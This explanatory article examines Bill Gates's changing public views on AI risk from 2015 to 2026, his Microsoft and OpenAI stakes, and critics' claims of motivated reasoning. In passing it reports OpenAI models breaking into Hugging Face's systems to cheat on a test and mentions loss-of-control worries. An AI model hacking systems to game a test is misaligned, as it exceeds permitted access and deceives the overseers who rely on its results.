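# Critics on Bill Gates's AI optimism and his Microsoft–OpenAI ties

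## What Gates has said about AI risk, 2015 to 2026

Bill Gates co-founded the software company Microsoft in 1975, ran it until 2000 and sat on its board until 2020. He now works mainly as a philanthropist, through the Gates Foundation. His widely quoted views on artificial intelligence have shifted. He worried about it in 2015, called its risks manageable in 2023, and warned in August 2026 that it may do more harm than good. Over the same period, Microsoft became one of the largest investors in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Critics therefore ask whether Gates's view of the risks followed the evidence or his interests. They accuse him of motivated reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion because one wants it to be true, often without noticing.

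Testing the charge requires knowing what Gates was optimistic about. People who expect AI to become enormously capable can still disagree about how much good it will do, how likely misuse and mass job loss are, and how likely loss of control is (AI systems acting against their makers' wishes in ways the makers cannot stop or correct). Gates's views on these questions did not all change together.

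### Worry at a distance, 2015 to 2017

In a Reddit question-and-answer session on 28 January 2015, a user asked Gates how much of an existential threat superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks) would be. "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence," he replied, as quoted in Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*. He expected that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which "should be positive if we manage it well", and that a few decades later they would be intelligent enough to worry about. He agreed with Elon Musk on this and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. *Bill Gates on Reddit* (Hutt, 2016) reports that he again sided with Musk, and with the physicist Stephen Hawking, in another Reddit session in March 2016.

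Early on, Gates was alarmed about controlling AI, but he thought the problem was decades away and was fairly optimistic about the years before it. He was also enthusiastic about the field, and at Columbia University in 2017 he named AI as the industry he would enter if he were starting again.

### The reassurances of 2023

Gates gave his most unqualified reassurance on a Financial Times podcast on 1 March 2023. According to Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk says A.I. is 'quite dangerous technology'*, the interviewer asked whether "strong A.I." worried him, and Gates said, "It's fine, there's no threat." This is hard to reconcile with what he said in 2015. He may have had less capable systems in mind, since Microsoft had just put ChatGPT's technology into its Bing search engine and a New York Times columnist had coaxed the chatbot into declaring its love for him. Gates remarked in the same interview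 that "you have to provoke it quite a bit". But later that month he used "strong" AI to mean machines that can do everything a human brain can.

In his post *The Age of AI has Begun*, Gates describes challenging OpenAI in mid-2022 to train a model that could pass an Advanced Placement biology exam, a test of college-level work. He expected it to take two or three years. By September the model had answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly, and an outside expert gave it the top mark overall. Gates called this the most important advance since the graphical user interface. He expected AI to bring large gains in child health and in schools, and to help with climate change. He also wrote that superintelligent AIs "are in our future", perhaps a decade away or perhaps a century. They could possibly run out of control, he wrote, but "this problem is no more urgent today than it was before"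 the latest advances, because none of them had brought strong AI substantially closer. He added that AI still could not set its own goals or control the physical world.

Gates had just watched a model do in months what he had thought would take years. He raised his estimate of what AI could do but, somewhat oddly, did not treat the control problem as any more urgent. In his defense, passing a biology exam is very different from setting goals. Still, when a timeline ranges from ten years to a hundred, a surprise that large should shift it toward the shorter end.

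In May, Gates opposed a six-month pause in advanced AI development, which more than 1,000 technologists and researchers, including Musk, had called for in an open letter. "If you just pause the good guys and you don't pause everyone else," he told ABC, "you're probably hurting yourself." Bove (2023), in *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk's call to pause new A.I. research*, also quotes him as saying "we're all scared that a bad guy could grab it". His objection is about competition, so it would apply equally if AI were very dangerous, and it doesn't show what he would think of a pause that bound everyone.

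On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include "Bill Gates, Gates Ventures", and TIME reported in July that he had signed. His signature complicates any simple account of a turn to optimism, because it shows that he had not dismissed the danger. It is weak evidence of independence from the industry, however, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer also signed, and the statement committed its signatories to nothing.

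### The argument of the 2023 essay

On 11 July 2023 Gates published the post that critics quote most, *The risks of AI are real but manageable* (hereafter the 2023 essay). He begins with the history of cars, which led to crashes, but "we didn't ban cars"; people introduced speed limits, safety standards and drunk-driving laws. He thinks AI is now where cars were before seat belts.

Gates then goes through the risks and finds a precedent for most of them. He compares deepfakes, convincing fabricated audio or video, to the email scams that most people learned to spot, and students handing in machine-written essays to the arrival of pocket calculators. He cites nuclear non-proliferation treaties as a precedent for dealing with an arms race in cyberweapons, and suggests a global body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He expects the effect on jobs to be "as big as the introduction of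 the PC" but less dramatic than the Industrial Revolution, and he is sure that the demand for teachers and carers will "never go away".

Besides citing precedent, Gates claims that AI can fight the harms AI causes. He points to a deepfake detector built by Intel and says the tools that help hackers find flaws in software also help defenders find them sooner. He again argues against a pause, saying that defenders must keep working because criminals will not stop. He also says governments can adapt old laws, as they did when they applied fraud law to the internet, and pass new ones, such as laws on labelling deepfakes.

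Gates's argument relies mainly on precedents, and the nuclear one weakens it. Governments restricted who could have nuclear technology, rather than letting it spread and adding safety measures later, as they did with cars. Cars and calculators do nothing until somebody uses them, so a good record with them is little evidence of how well people would manage machines that pursue their own goals.

Gates partly concedes this by leaving such machines out. He writes that he is "not dealing with" the arrival of an AI that can master whatever it is taught, only with risks that already exist or soon will. He asks whether anyone should build a "super AI" at all, gives no answer, and adds that such worries "should not come at the expense of the more immediate ones". The word "manageable" in his title therefore never covered loss of control, and people who quote it as his verdict on AI risk in general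 are reading too much into it. But leaving the subject out was also a judgement, and he made it while allowing that such an AI might be only ten years away.

### Free intelligence, 2025 to January 2026

By early 2025 his forecasts were much bolder. Two years earlier he had listed teaching and caring for patients among the things software would never do. Now he spoke of "free intelligence", with good medical advice and tutoring costing almost nothing, and told the television host Jimmy Fallon that within ten years people would not be needed "for most things". The headline of The Nightly's *Bill Gates* listed doctors and teachers among those AI would replace.

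His tone nonetheless remained optimistic. In the summer of 2025 the speed of progress surprised him, but he told an interviewer that higher productivity could mean smaller classes and longer holidays, "so it's not a bad thing", Coacci (2025) reported in Fortune. His annual letter of January 2026 was more guarded, though Pringle (2026) summarised him as ranking AI above the wheel, electricity and the internet. The two dangers he singled out, bad actors (especially bioterrorists) and job disruption, both concern what people do with AI.

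### The 2026 essay and the letter to Congress

On 26 August 2026 Gates published *The turbulent AI era is here. The choices we make now are critical* (the 2026 essay), which is nearly 6,000 words long. He wrote that AI would be "the greatest equalizer ever invented, or the worst source of injustice", and that preparing for it should be the world's top priority.

Jobs take up much of the essay. Earlier shifts, such as the move from farms to offices, took generations and created new work for human minds. AI can do that mental work as well, so he expects many jobs to disappear permanently. In the extracts that the Italian newspaper Il Foglio ran as *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*, he says competition would drive this. When one company automates and cuts its prices, its competitors have to follow, and start-ups replace any that refuse. He expects the largest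 change once AI makes almost no errors, because employers can then drop human supervision.

He also warns of cyberattacks, bioweapons, autonomous weapons, and AI companions that stunt children's social development. He gives less space to loss of control, which he mentions in a parenthesis in one heading, "AI will empower people (and perhaps AIs) to do more harm", and in a remark that AI systems "already occasionally act in ways their designers didn't intend". The abridged reprint, *Guest essay*, also includes that remark.

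His remedies are new national and international institutions, a tax on robots and AI tokens (the small units of text in which companies meter AI use), and "Human Reserved" work, his term for jobs, such as elder care, that machines could do but society keeps for people. In 2023 he had thought such work would not need deliberate protection.

He was blunter in interviews. In Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), he said that "on the current course and speed" there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome". In the essay he wrote that if there were a credible plan to slow AI worldwide, "I would likely support it", though he did not expect one. This is consistent with his objection in 2023 to a pause that only some would observe, but at that time he showed no wish for a slowdown of any kind.

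On 4 December 2026 he followed the essay with an open letter to the incoming Congress. In August his feelings about the speed of AI had been "more complicated" than about earlier inventions; now they were simply "different". Gates, in *My open letter to Congress about AI*, called the comparison with personal computers and the internet "totally misleading", which was very nearly the comparison he had relied on in 2023. He set out seven steps for the first 100 days, listed in order by Stan (2026), in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*:

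1. Members of Congress and their staff use AI in their own work.
2. Congress funds trials of AI in public services and keeps human help available.
3. A single office in the executive branch directs AI policy across agencies.
4. The government tracks job losses, starts retraining now and changes tax rules to favour employing people.
5. Companies share safety evaluations with the government before releasing their most advanced models and report serious incidents, and regulators gain the power to enforce restrictions.
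6. Federal standards govern AI companions for children, with age checks.
7. The country strengthens its cyber and biological defences and builds an AI-based early warning system.

*Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* (Fried, 2026) reports that Gates's fifth step would also ban the release of sufficiently powerful models in forms that let users remove the safeguards. Gates endorsed restrictions recently proposed by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, and by OpenAI's leaders.

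### Which answers changed

| | How capable AI will become | How much good it will do | Misuse and job loss | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Superintelligent, but decades away | Positive at first, if managed well | Machines take over many jobs, which can be good | A real concern |
| March 2023 | Superintelligent in a decade or a century | Great, above all in health and schools | Governments should limit misuse; workers move to other tasks | Possible, but no more urgent than before |
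| July 2023 | Same range | Great | Real but manageable | Set aside |
| 2025 | People not needed "for most things" in ten years | Great; expertise nearly free | Productivity gains "not a bad thing" | – |
| August to December 2026 | Soon better than people at most tasks | Great, but harm may outweigh it | Imminent; many jobs gone for good | No longer a distant problem |

Gates's view of AI's benefits, shown in the second column, has barely changed. He still expects AI to transform medicine, farming and teaching, and to do more good than harm in the poorest countries. His estimate of AI's abilities has risen throughout the period. He reversed his position on jobs only after the summer of 2025, when he was still talking about longer holidays. He first treated loss of control as a concern, then gave it low priority, and later gave it more weight again. The extinction statement came in the middle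 of these changes and is hard to reconcile with the low priority he gave the issue. If self-interest affected his judgement, it most likely did so in what he said about control in the spring and summer of 2023.

### Why he says he changed his mind

One of Gates's two main reasons is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In an interview with The New York Times, carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), he said technology had truly stunned him three times: the graphical interface in 1980, OpenAI's demonstration in 2022 and Claude Code in 2026. Programming is the subject he knows best, and he said the new tools were "in a meaningful sense better than I am".

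The other reason is the industry's conduct. Gates told the Seattle technology site GeekWire that people in AI had for years named points at which they would stop and think hard: when AI made bioweapons or cyberattacks easier, when people came to depend on it emotionally, when it wiped out large numbers of jobs, and when its makers began to lose control. "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds," he said, adding that nobody was stopping. He had once described loss of control as "many years from now" but no longer did. He cited a podcast from earlier that month in which Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research said that developers understand less of what happens inside their systems as those systems improve.

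Claude Code alone cannot explain the change, because the 2022 demonstration stunned him just as much and left him an enthusiast. The thresholds explain more, and some can be checked. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on a test. Yet Fortune (2026) observed that Gates cited no specific example of AI's advances in the essay, so it is hard to tell which events moved him. The basic argument about control was not new to him either. In March 2023 he had named *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on that danger, among three books that shaped his thinking. By 2026 he seems to have come to believe that the danger was close.

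Gates also told The New York Times that other technology leaders are very worried in private but keep quiet, warning one another that candour is bad for "the next trillion dollars we're trying to raise". He was accusing them of hiding their beliefs for money. His critics suspect that money influenced him too, but by leading him to talk himself into his optimism.

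## Gates's financial and advisory ties to Microsoft and OpenAI

Gates stood to gain from AI's success, mainly as a Microsoft shareholder, and he also worked with people at both Microsoft and OpenAI. This gave him a conflict of interest, whether or not the prospect of gain swayed his judgement. The size of that conflict is harder to determine. Microsoft publishes its stake in OpenAI in its accounts, but Gates's current shareholding is uncertain, and much of the press reporting on his influence relies on unnamed executives.

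### His role as an adviser

Gates left Microsoft's board on 13 March 2020, saying he wanted more time for philanthropy, but stayed on as technical adviser to the chief executive, Satya Nadella. Vanian (2020), in *Bill Gates cuts formal ties with Microsoft*, thought the role was unlikely to extend to major strategic decisions. Gates described it more broadly, saying he would keep working with Nadella and Microsoft's senior technical staff to "help shape the vision" and meet the company's goals.

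In April 2024 Business Insider, citing unnamed current and former Microsoft executives, described a much larger role for Gates. According to Quartz's summary of the report, these sources said that Gates advised Nadella on AI strategy, reviewed products, recruited senior executives and had brokered the partnership with OpenAI. "His opinion is sought every time we make a major change," one said.

Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, replied that portraying Gates as "pulling strings" was "fundamentally inaccurate and at odds with reality", according to Laptop Mag's *Bill Gates isn't the conductor driving the Microsoft AI train*. Shaw did not dispute that Gates reviewed products and advised on strategy, which he could do without controlling the company. The article argues that Gates shaped Microsoft's AI plans mainly through ideas in his 1995 book *The Road Ahead*, but it cites no inside information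 for this.

Gates has since confirmed part of Business Insider's account. In an interview with GeekWire (2025) he said, "I certainly brainstorm with the product groups at Microsoft about what we're doing." He said the aim was to make sure that "Microsoft is in the lead", whether in AI that writes software or AI that discovers drugs. GeekWire described him as a part-time adviser who regularly met Nadella and the product teams. The claims that executives consult him on every major change, and that he brokered the OpenAI deal, are still based on unnamed sources.

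It is less clear whether Gates kept advising Microsoft throughout 2026. Wikipedia's article on him still listed the role as current in March, which is weak evidence, but neither he nor Microsoft appears to have announced an end to it.

### His dealings with OpenAI

Gates had worked with OpenAI since 2016, according to Fortune (2023). That was a year after OpenAI began as a non-profit and three years before Microsoft invested in it. Business Insider's sources gave the same date and said he had been courting the company and Sam Altman ever since. One source called Gates and Altman "good friends" and said OpenAI took Gates's advice seriously.

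Yet Gates seems to have doubted Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion in 2019. Nadella recalled him saying, "Yeah, you're going to burn this billion dollars." Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet*, reports that Nadella linked the remark to OpenAI's non-profit status. Nadella was speaking six years later and began with "I think". The story also flatters him, since he made the investment anyway.

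If the story is right, it weakens the claim that Gates brokered the partnership. He could still have introduced the two sides while thinking the investment a bad one, or helped only with later deals. Nadella also recalled needing the board's approval. Gates was a director at the time, but his vote is not public.

His doubts had gone by September 2022, when people from OpenAI came to his house and showed him the model that had passed the biology exam. The public did not get ChatGPT until the end of November. Gates therefore had better evidence of what AI could do than most commentators had, but he got it from a company whose success would benefit Microsoft.

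### What Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is worth

Microsoft invested again in 2021 and announced a much larger commitment in January 2023, weeks before Gates told the Financial Times podcast that there was "no threat". Its commitments totaled $13 billion, of which it had paid $11.6 billion by the end of September 2025, according to a filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*.

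On 28 October 2025 OpenAI restructured, leaving Microsoft with 27% of the company. Quiroz-Gutierrez valued that stake at about $135 billion, roughly ten times what Microsoft had committed. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

The stake has since fallen as a percentage but risen in value. It was still about 27% at the end of March 2026, according to a commentary on bubbles.town. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), the company's annual report to regulators, puts it at about 25% on 30 June, counting all convertible holdings as ordinary shares. By then Microsoft had paid in $11.9 billion.

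The report gives no market value for the stake, but O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, gave OpenAI's valuation in June as $852 billion, which would make a quarter of the company worth roughly $213 billion. Microsoft might not be able to sell at that price. OpenAI had just filed confidential papers for a stock-market listing, which would set a public price for the stake, but it had not decided when to go ahead.

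In its own accounts, Microsoft records a far smaller figure of $12.0 billion for OpenAI and all its other investments of the same accounting type combined. It bases the value of its OpenAI stake on the assets on OpenAI's books, not on what investors would pay for the shares. Most of the $213 billion therefore reflects expectations of future profits. OpenAI was still losing money in 2026, and Windows Central reported that Microsoft's figures implied a loss of about $11.5 billion in one quarter of 2025. Because OpenAI's valuation depends heavily on investors' confidence, its owners have reason to care what prominent people say about AI.

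Microsoft also makes money as a supplier to OpenAI. In the year to June 2026, it took in $24.1 billion from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including a share of OpenAI's own revenue. This is nearly twice the total Microsoft has promised to invest in OpenAI.

### Gates's shares and the Trust's shares

The Gates Foundation Trust, which holds and invests the Gates Foundation's endowment, has sold all of its Microsoft shares. The endowment is separate from Gates's personal fortune, but headlines in May 2026 gave the impression that Gates himself no longer had a financial interest in Microsoft or OpenAI. One example is Daily Investor's *Bill Gates sells all of his Microsoft shares* (2026), though the article itself correctly names the Trust as the seller.

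The Trust's sale is well documented in its 13Fs, the quarterly forms on which large investment managers in the United States must list certain shareholdings. Its form for 31 March 2026 lists no Microsoft shares, as MT Newswires' *Gates Foundation Sells Remaining Stake in Microsoft* (2026) reported, whereas the form for the previous quarter listed about 7.7 million. The forms show holdings at the end of each quarter but not sale prices, so the widely reported figure of $3.2 billion is an estimate of what the shares were worth in May.

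That sale completed a sell-off that the Trust began in the last quarter of 2023, after Gates had published the 2023 essay. GeekWire (2026) interpreted the final sale as a continuation of that process, not a loss of faith in Microsoft. At its peak in the third quarter of 2022, Microsoft made up about 27% of the Trust's holdings, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Bill Gates's Full Microsoft Exit Shouldn't Have Come as a Surprise*. Most of the selling came late. The Trust still had 26.2 million shares in mid-2025 and cut them by 65% in the next three months, according to quarterly figures in HoldingsIntel's *Gates Foundation Trust's holdings in Microsoft Corporation*.

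GeekWire calls the Trust independently managed, meaning independent of the foundation. Maliarenko (2026), in *Bill Gates' foundation sold its entire stake in Microsoft*, notes that Gates is the Trust's sole trustee and influences its investment decisions. The Trust's sales may therefore partly reflect his views, but they don't provide information about the shares he owns himself, because the Trust's 13F covers only its own holdings.

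Maliarenko cites a figure from the magazine Barron's, based on data from the company FactSet, that Gates himself holds 103 million Microsoft shares worth $43 billion. That would be about 1.4% of the company and roughly two-fifths of his fortune, which Forbes estimated at $102.9 billion.

The figure may be out of date, since Maliarenko gives no filing or date for it. Gates had to disclose his shares while he was a director, and FactSet may still be using a number from that period. IBTimes UK reports that a large block of Microsoft shares moved into the Trust in 2022. If Gates was the donor, a figure from before then would be too high. He seems to have no duty to correct it, because American disclosure rules apply mainly to directors, senior executives and owners of more than 5% of a company. He is no longer a director and appears to own far less than 5%.

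Nor is there any public record of Gates owning a piece of OpenAI directly. His known financial interest in it runs through Microsoft.

### How much of a Microsoft shareholder's interest is in OpenAI

Anyone who owns Microsoft shares indirectly owns part of OpenAI. In October 2025, Microsoft owned 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $135 billion. Someone who owned 1% of Microsoft at the time therefore indirectly owned 0.27% of OpenAI, worth about $1.35 billion.

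News of the restructuring pushed Microsoft's market value above $4 trillion, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft's AI Bet Keeps Paying Off Across Cloud, Copilot and Code*, so the same person's 1% of Microsoft was worth over $40 billion, about 30 times the indirect stake in OpenAI. Adding the two amounts would count the OpenAI stake twice, because Microsoft's share price already includes whatever investors think its part of OpenAI is worth.

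The table repeats the calculation with figures from mid-2026, when Microsoft had about 7.43 billion shares. It uses a share price of about $417, which is implied by FactSet's figures for Gates.

| | Indirect stake in OpenAI | Value of indirect stake | Value of Microsoft shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of 1% of Microsoft, October 2025 | 0.27% | $1.35 billion | Over $40 billion |
| Owner of 1% of Microsoft, mid-2026 | 0.25% | About $2.1 billion | About $31 billion |
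| Gates in mid-2026, if he owned 103 million shares | 0.35% | About $3 billion | About $43 billion |

OpenAI's share of the total grew from about 3% to about 7% in well under a year, because OpenAI's valuation rose while Microsoft's stock fell. That share is still small, so critics who concentrate on OpenAI are focusing on the lesser of Gates's two interests.

Microsoft's exposure to AI extends beyond its stake in OpenAI. GeekWire reported that the company expected capital spending of roughly $190 billion in 2026, and much of that is for AI data centres. If customers or governments turned against AI, Microsoft's shareholders would lose much more than the value of the OpenAI stake.

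AI's success does not always help Microsoft's shareholders, who gain most if Microsoft also does better at AI than its rivals. By the middle of May 2026, Microsoft's shares had fallen more than 12% that year, which Maliarenko attributes partly to competition from Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

### Where the money would go

In May 2025 Gates pledged to give away virtually all his wealth over the next 20 years through the Gates Foundation, which is to close in 2045. He told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by the Chronicle of Philanthropy, that he had "just a bit over $100 billion" outside the foundation, and that some of it would go to his children and some to his own spending. He added that all profits from his climate investments go to the foundation. His pledge, reprinted in Circle MENA's *Bill Gates on why he plans to give away all his wealth*, includes a similar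 promise about profits from two areas of work he supports outside the foundation.

Gates responded to this suspicion in the 2026 essay, writing that his views on AI "are not motivated by the potential to make money for myself", a line quoted in AV Club's *Bill Gates has concerns about all this AI stuff* (2026). According to Gizmodo's *Bill Gates Warns Humanity About AI*, he also said that profits from his active technology investments go solely to his foundation. It is unclear whether "active" investments include Microsoft shares he has owned since founding the company, but the 2025 pledge would cover most of their value either way.

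If Gates keeps his pledge to give away nearly all his wealth, he will end up with little of whatever AI earns him. He is also so rich that a few billion dollars more would hardly change how he lives. Personal enrichment is therefore a weak explanation for his optimism.

The money could still matter to him because of what the foundation can do with it. A 10% rise in Microsoft's share price would add about $4.3 billion to a holding of 103 million shares, nearly half of the $9 billion the foundation has committed to distributing in 2026. He may also want the company he founded to succeed, and giving away his shares would not change that. He told GeekWire in 2025 that how well Microsoft was doing was "a great thrill for me".

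## The charge of motivated reasoning and the defences

Gates's shares and his work for Microsoft gave him a conflict of interest. His critics usually want to prove more than that, and they tend to run three claims together:

1. Gates had a conflict of interest.
2. The conflict changed what he believed or said.
3. His view of AI was therefore wrong.

Gates's shareholdings and job titles are enough to prove a conflict of interest. Showing that the conflict changed his views requires evidence of how he would otherwise have spoken, such as private remarks that contradict his public ones, or a change of mind that tracked his finances more closely than the news. Whether he was wrong is a separate question that depends on facts about AI.

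None of these claims proves the next. A seat-belt factory owner who says that seat belts save lives has a conflict of interest, but he may have believed it before he bought the factory, and he is right either way. A conflict of interest is a good reason to check someone's arguments before trusting them, but it doesn't show whether those arguments are sound.

### Critics who argue from money

The columnist Cheryl Chumley argued in The Washington Times in April 2023 that Gates opposed a pause in AI development because he had money in AI. An open letter had called for the pause two weeks earlier. She noted that he owned over 1% of Microsoft, that the shares paid him about $300 million a year, and that Microsoft was reportedly putting $10 billion into OpenAI. She also accused him of profiting from Covid vaccines, since his foundation had sold its shares in the vaccine maker BioNTech for a large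 gain.

These facts establish a conflict of interest. As evidence of Gates's motive, Chumley relied on Kevin Baragona, a signatory of the open letter. Baragona told the Daily Mail that Gates and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had not signed because "they're signing the checks to expedite AI's progress". But Baragona prefaced this by saying he could "only speculate", and his explanation fits Gates badly because Gates had left Microsoft's board three years earlier. Chumley also cited a remark by Gates, reported in 2019, that a breakthrough in machine learning would be worth ten Microsofts. Gates was already a large Microsoft shareholder then, but the remark shows that his enthusiasm predated the 2023 investment.

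Three weeks after her column, the stock market showed how much AI could be worth to him. Microsoft mentioned AI more than 50 times on an earnings call, according to Pringle (2023), in *Bill Gates got $2 billion richer after Microsoft mentioned A.I*. Its shares rose by $19.95 the next day, or 7.2%. Small (2023), in *Bill Gates Became $2 Billion Richer Today*, credits Gates with about 103 million shares, which gives a gain of roughly $2 billion. (Barron's gave the same number three years later, so either Gates's holding had not changed or the press was repeating an old figure.)

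Investors were reacting to Microsoft's results, and nothing suggests that Gates's interviews move the share price, so he had little to gain by talking up the stock. But even without a plan to make money, a man whose fortune rises with AI may find the case for AI more convincing than he otherwise would.

Henshall (2023), in *Why Bill Gates Isn’t Too Worried About the Risks of AI*, wrote that Gates "has a lot riding on the future of AI" but did not claim that this had swayed him. Henshall's list of what Gates's 2023 essay left out is more useful to critics. Gates did not mention the Kenyan workers, employed by an OpenAI contractor, who earned less than $2 an hour, or the writers suing OpenAI and Meta for training AI on their books. Both omissions spared OpenAI embarrassment, as one would expect if his interests had influenced him. But they are weak evidence of that influence, because Gates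 did discuss AI's biases and its tendency to make things up, which also embarrassed OpenAI, and he had set out to cover the concerns he heard most often.

Gates's financial interest in AI also went beyond Microsoft. Two days after the 2023 essay, Pringle (2023) noted in *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* that Gates had "just helped mint another A.I. unicorn", a start-up worth more than $1 billion.

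PC Gamer objected to both Gates's financial interest and his reasoning. In 2024 The Verge asked Gates how he would feel if AI tools that Microsoft had worked on made disinformation much worse. He replied that people could already "type misinformation into a word processor", and that he wasn't sure AI changed much apart from deepfakes. The magazine's writer objected that deepfakes are the main problem, because they are far more convincing than typed text and people often keep a false belief after seeing it disproved. This is a good objection, and it doesn't depend on Gates owning shares.

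The writer then said that Gates's attitude was no surprise, given his more than $40 billion in Microsoft stock, but conceded that he might back AI because he "truly believes" it will do good. That belief could explain his newer investments. It explains less about his Microsoft shares, which he has because he founded the company, although faith in AI may be a reason he has kept them.

### Critics who argue that he was wrong

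In March 2023, Elon Musk answered a tweet about *The Age of AI has Begun* by recalling his early meetings with Gates: "His understanding of A.I. was limited. Still is." He gave no example. *Elon Musk takes a shot at Bill Gates in ongoing feud* (Pringle, 2023) describes years of quarrels between the two over Covid and climate change, and Musk had dismissed an earlier Gates essay on electric trucks with "He has no clue". Musk also had his own interests in AI, and launched a rival company, xAI, that year. His remark is poor evidence about Gates. If it were true, it would weaken the charge of motivated reasoning, because someone who doesn't understand AI can underrate its dangers without being biased by his shares.

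In 2025, after Gates said that within ten years people would not be needed "for most things", Eric Hal Schwartz made a more detailed criticism in TechRadar's *Why Bill Gates is wrong about AI*. Schwartz argued that Gates overestimated what AI would replace. He said that chatbots still invented facts, that AI companies were running short of good training data and might be nearing a plateau, and that pupils and patients would want a human being even if a machine did the job as well. He did not criticise Gates's motives, and praised his wish to help people who have too few teachers and doctors.

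The expected plateau did not happen, and by August 2026 Gates was saying that AI was better than he was at programming. Schwartz's point about what people want has held up better, and Gates partly conceded it in 2026 when he proposed reserving some jobs for people.

AI-safety writers instead thought Gates gave too little weight to the danger. If Schwartz had been right about the plateau, loss of control would have been further off and Gates's calm easier to justify. So critics who call him "too optimistic" may be making opposite claims about how capable AI will become.

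Safety writers seem to have written fairly little about the 2023 essay, even though Gates had set their main concern aside, and they addressed his arguments more than his motives. They found his case for optimism about deepfakes, jobs and schools reasonable, but said it covered only AI below a certain level of ability. They objected more to his March 2023 claim that the latest breakthroughs had not brought strong AI substantially closer, which is a criticism of how well he was following the field.

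The critics could have made more of the opening of Gates's 2023 essay, which OODA Loop reproduces. Gates asks what would happen if an AI decided that people were no longer any use to it and tried to get rid of them. He calls this and other worries fair, then says there is good reason to think "we can deal with them", because people have dealt with new technologies before. He says only later that he is leaving such systems out. A reader could easily come away reassured about a danger that he never analysed. This is a fault in the essay, but careless structure would explain it as well as self-interest would.

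The journalist Tim Schwab has made a broader case against Gates's influence. His 2023 book *The Bill Gates Problem* treats Gates's philanthropy as a means of gaining political power, according to Capital Research Center's *Bill Gates, Big Philanthropy, and the troubles they create* (2025). Schwab's argument is about the foundation, not specifically about AI. In an article for The Nation, he criticized the documentary *Inside Bill's Brain* for relying on people in Gates's "sphere of financial influence". One of them was a school principal, and the film did not mention that the foundation had given the school $80 million.

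The same problem could affect Gates's own beliefs. If the people around him depend on his money, or work at Microsoft or OpenAI, he may hear few objections, and his judgement could suffer even if he has no wish to profit. But he had at least come across the main objection, in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

### What the timing shows

The sequence of events in 2022 and 2023 looks suspicious. Gates saw OpenAI's model pass the biology exam in September 2022, and Microsoft announced its largest investment in the company in January 2023. By 2 February he was calling AI like ChatGPT "every bit as important as the PC, as the internet" (Mollman, 2023, *Bill Gates says A.I. like ChatGPT is 'every bit as important'*). A month later he said on the Financial Times podcast that there was "no threat".

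Critics can say that Gates's reassurance about AI followed Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. His defenders can answer that the models had suddenly become much better, which led Microsoft to invest more and Gates to grow more excited. If so, his optimism would have come soon after the investment even if the investment had no effect on him, so the order of events can't settle which account is right.

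Gates already had this conflict of interest in 2015, when he was a large Microsoft shareholder and was worried about superintelligence. Owning the shares can't by itself explain why he later sounded calmer, although AI had become much more important to their value by 2023.

The 2022 demonstration is a good defence of Gates's excitement about what AI could do, but his surprise at it should have made him less calm about whether AI can be controlled. Critics would do better to focus on this mismatch than on his general enthusiasm, though it could have been an honest mistake.

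### How well the defences hold up

Some of Gates's past judgements suggest that he didn't simply endorse whatever Microsoft was buying. Satya Nadella recalls Gates telling him that the first investment in OpenAI would "burn this billion dollars". But Gates was doubting the return on the money, which is weak evidence of how he would judge safety once Microsoft had invested. His own account is also warmer. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Bill Gates Predicts 'The Age of AI Has Begun'*, he says that he had been meeting OpenAI's team since 2016 and "was impressed by their steady progress". He could have admired the research and still thought it a bad investment.

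A later example is better, because Microsoft already had billions of dollars at stake. In July 2024 Gates expected "two more turns of the crank" from building bigger language models, but did not think scale alone would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most mental work. Kahn (2024) contrasts this with the much bolder forecast in his title, *A former OpenAI researcher sees a clear path to AGI this decade*. Someone trying to promote OpenAI would hardly have played down the method behind its success. But the same doubt made dangerous AI seem further away, so it also fits with Gates's calm about controlling AI.

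Gates's hopes for AI in health and education are a defence against the charge that he cared only about profit. His foundation had worked in both fields for years, and he didn't expect companies to do this work unaided. "Market forces won't naturally produce AI products and services that help the poorest," he wrote in March 2023, as quoted by Fortune (2023). The foundation later chose 48 projects, mostly in health, farming or education in poorer countries, for AI grants of up to $100,000 each. It raised the total from $3 million to as much as $5 million because so many people applied, GeekWire reported. The total is very small for a foundation of its size, but the grants are consistent with his stated beliefs.

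Gates's hopes for AI can be sincere and still too high. *Promise to Practice*, a 2026 review by a working group of the Consortium of Universities for Global Health, treats AI as potentially transformative for health but says that critical questions remain about the evidence, who has access, and who designs and oversees the tools. Large benefits would also not make loss of control less likely. Expecting such benefits might even give Gates an unselfish reason for motivated reasoning, because someone who expects AI to save millions of children strongly wants to believe that it is safe to build.

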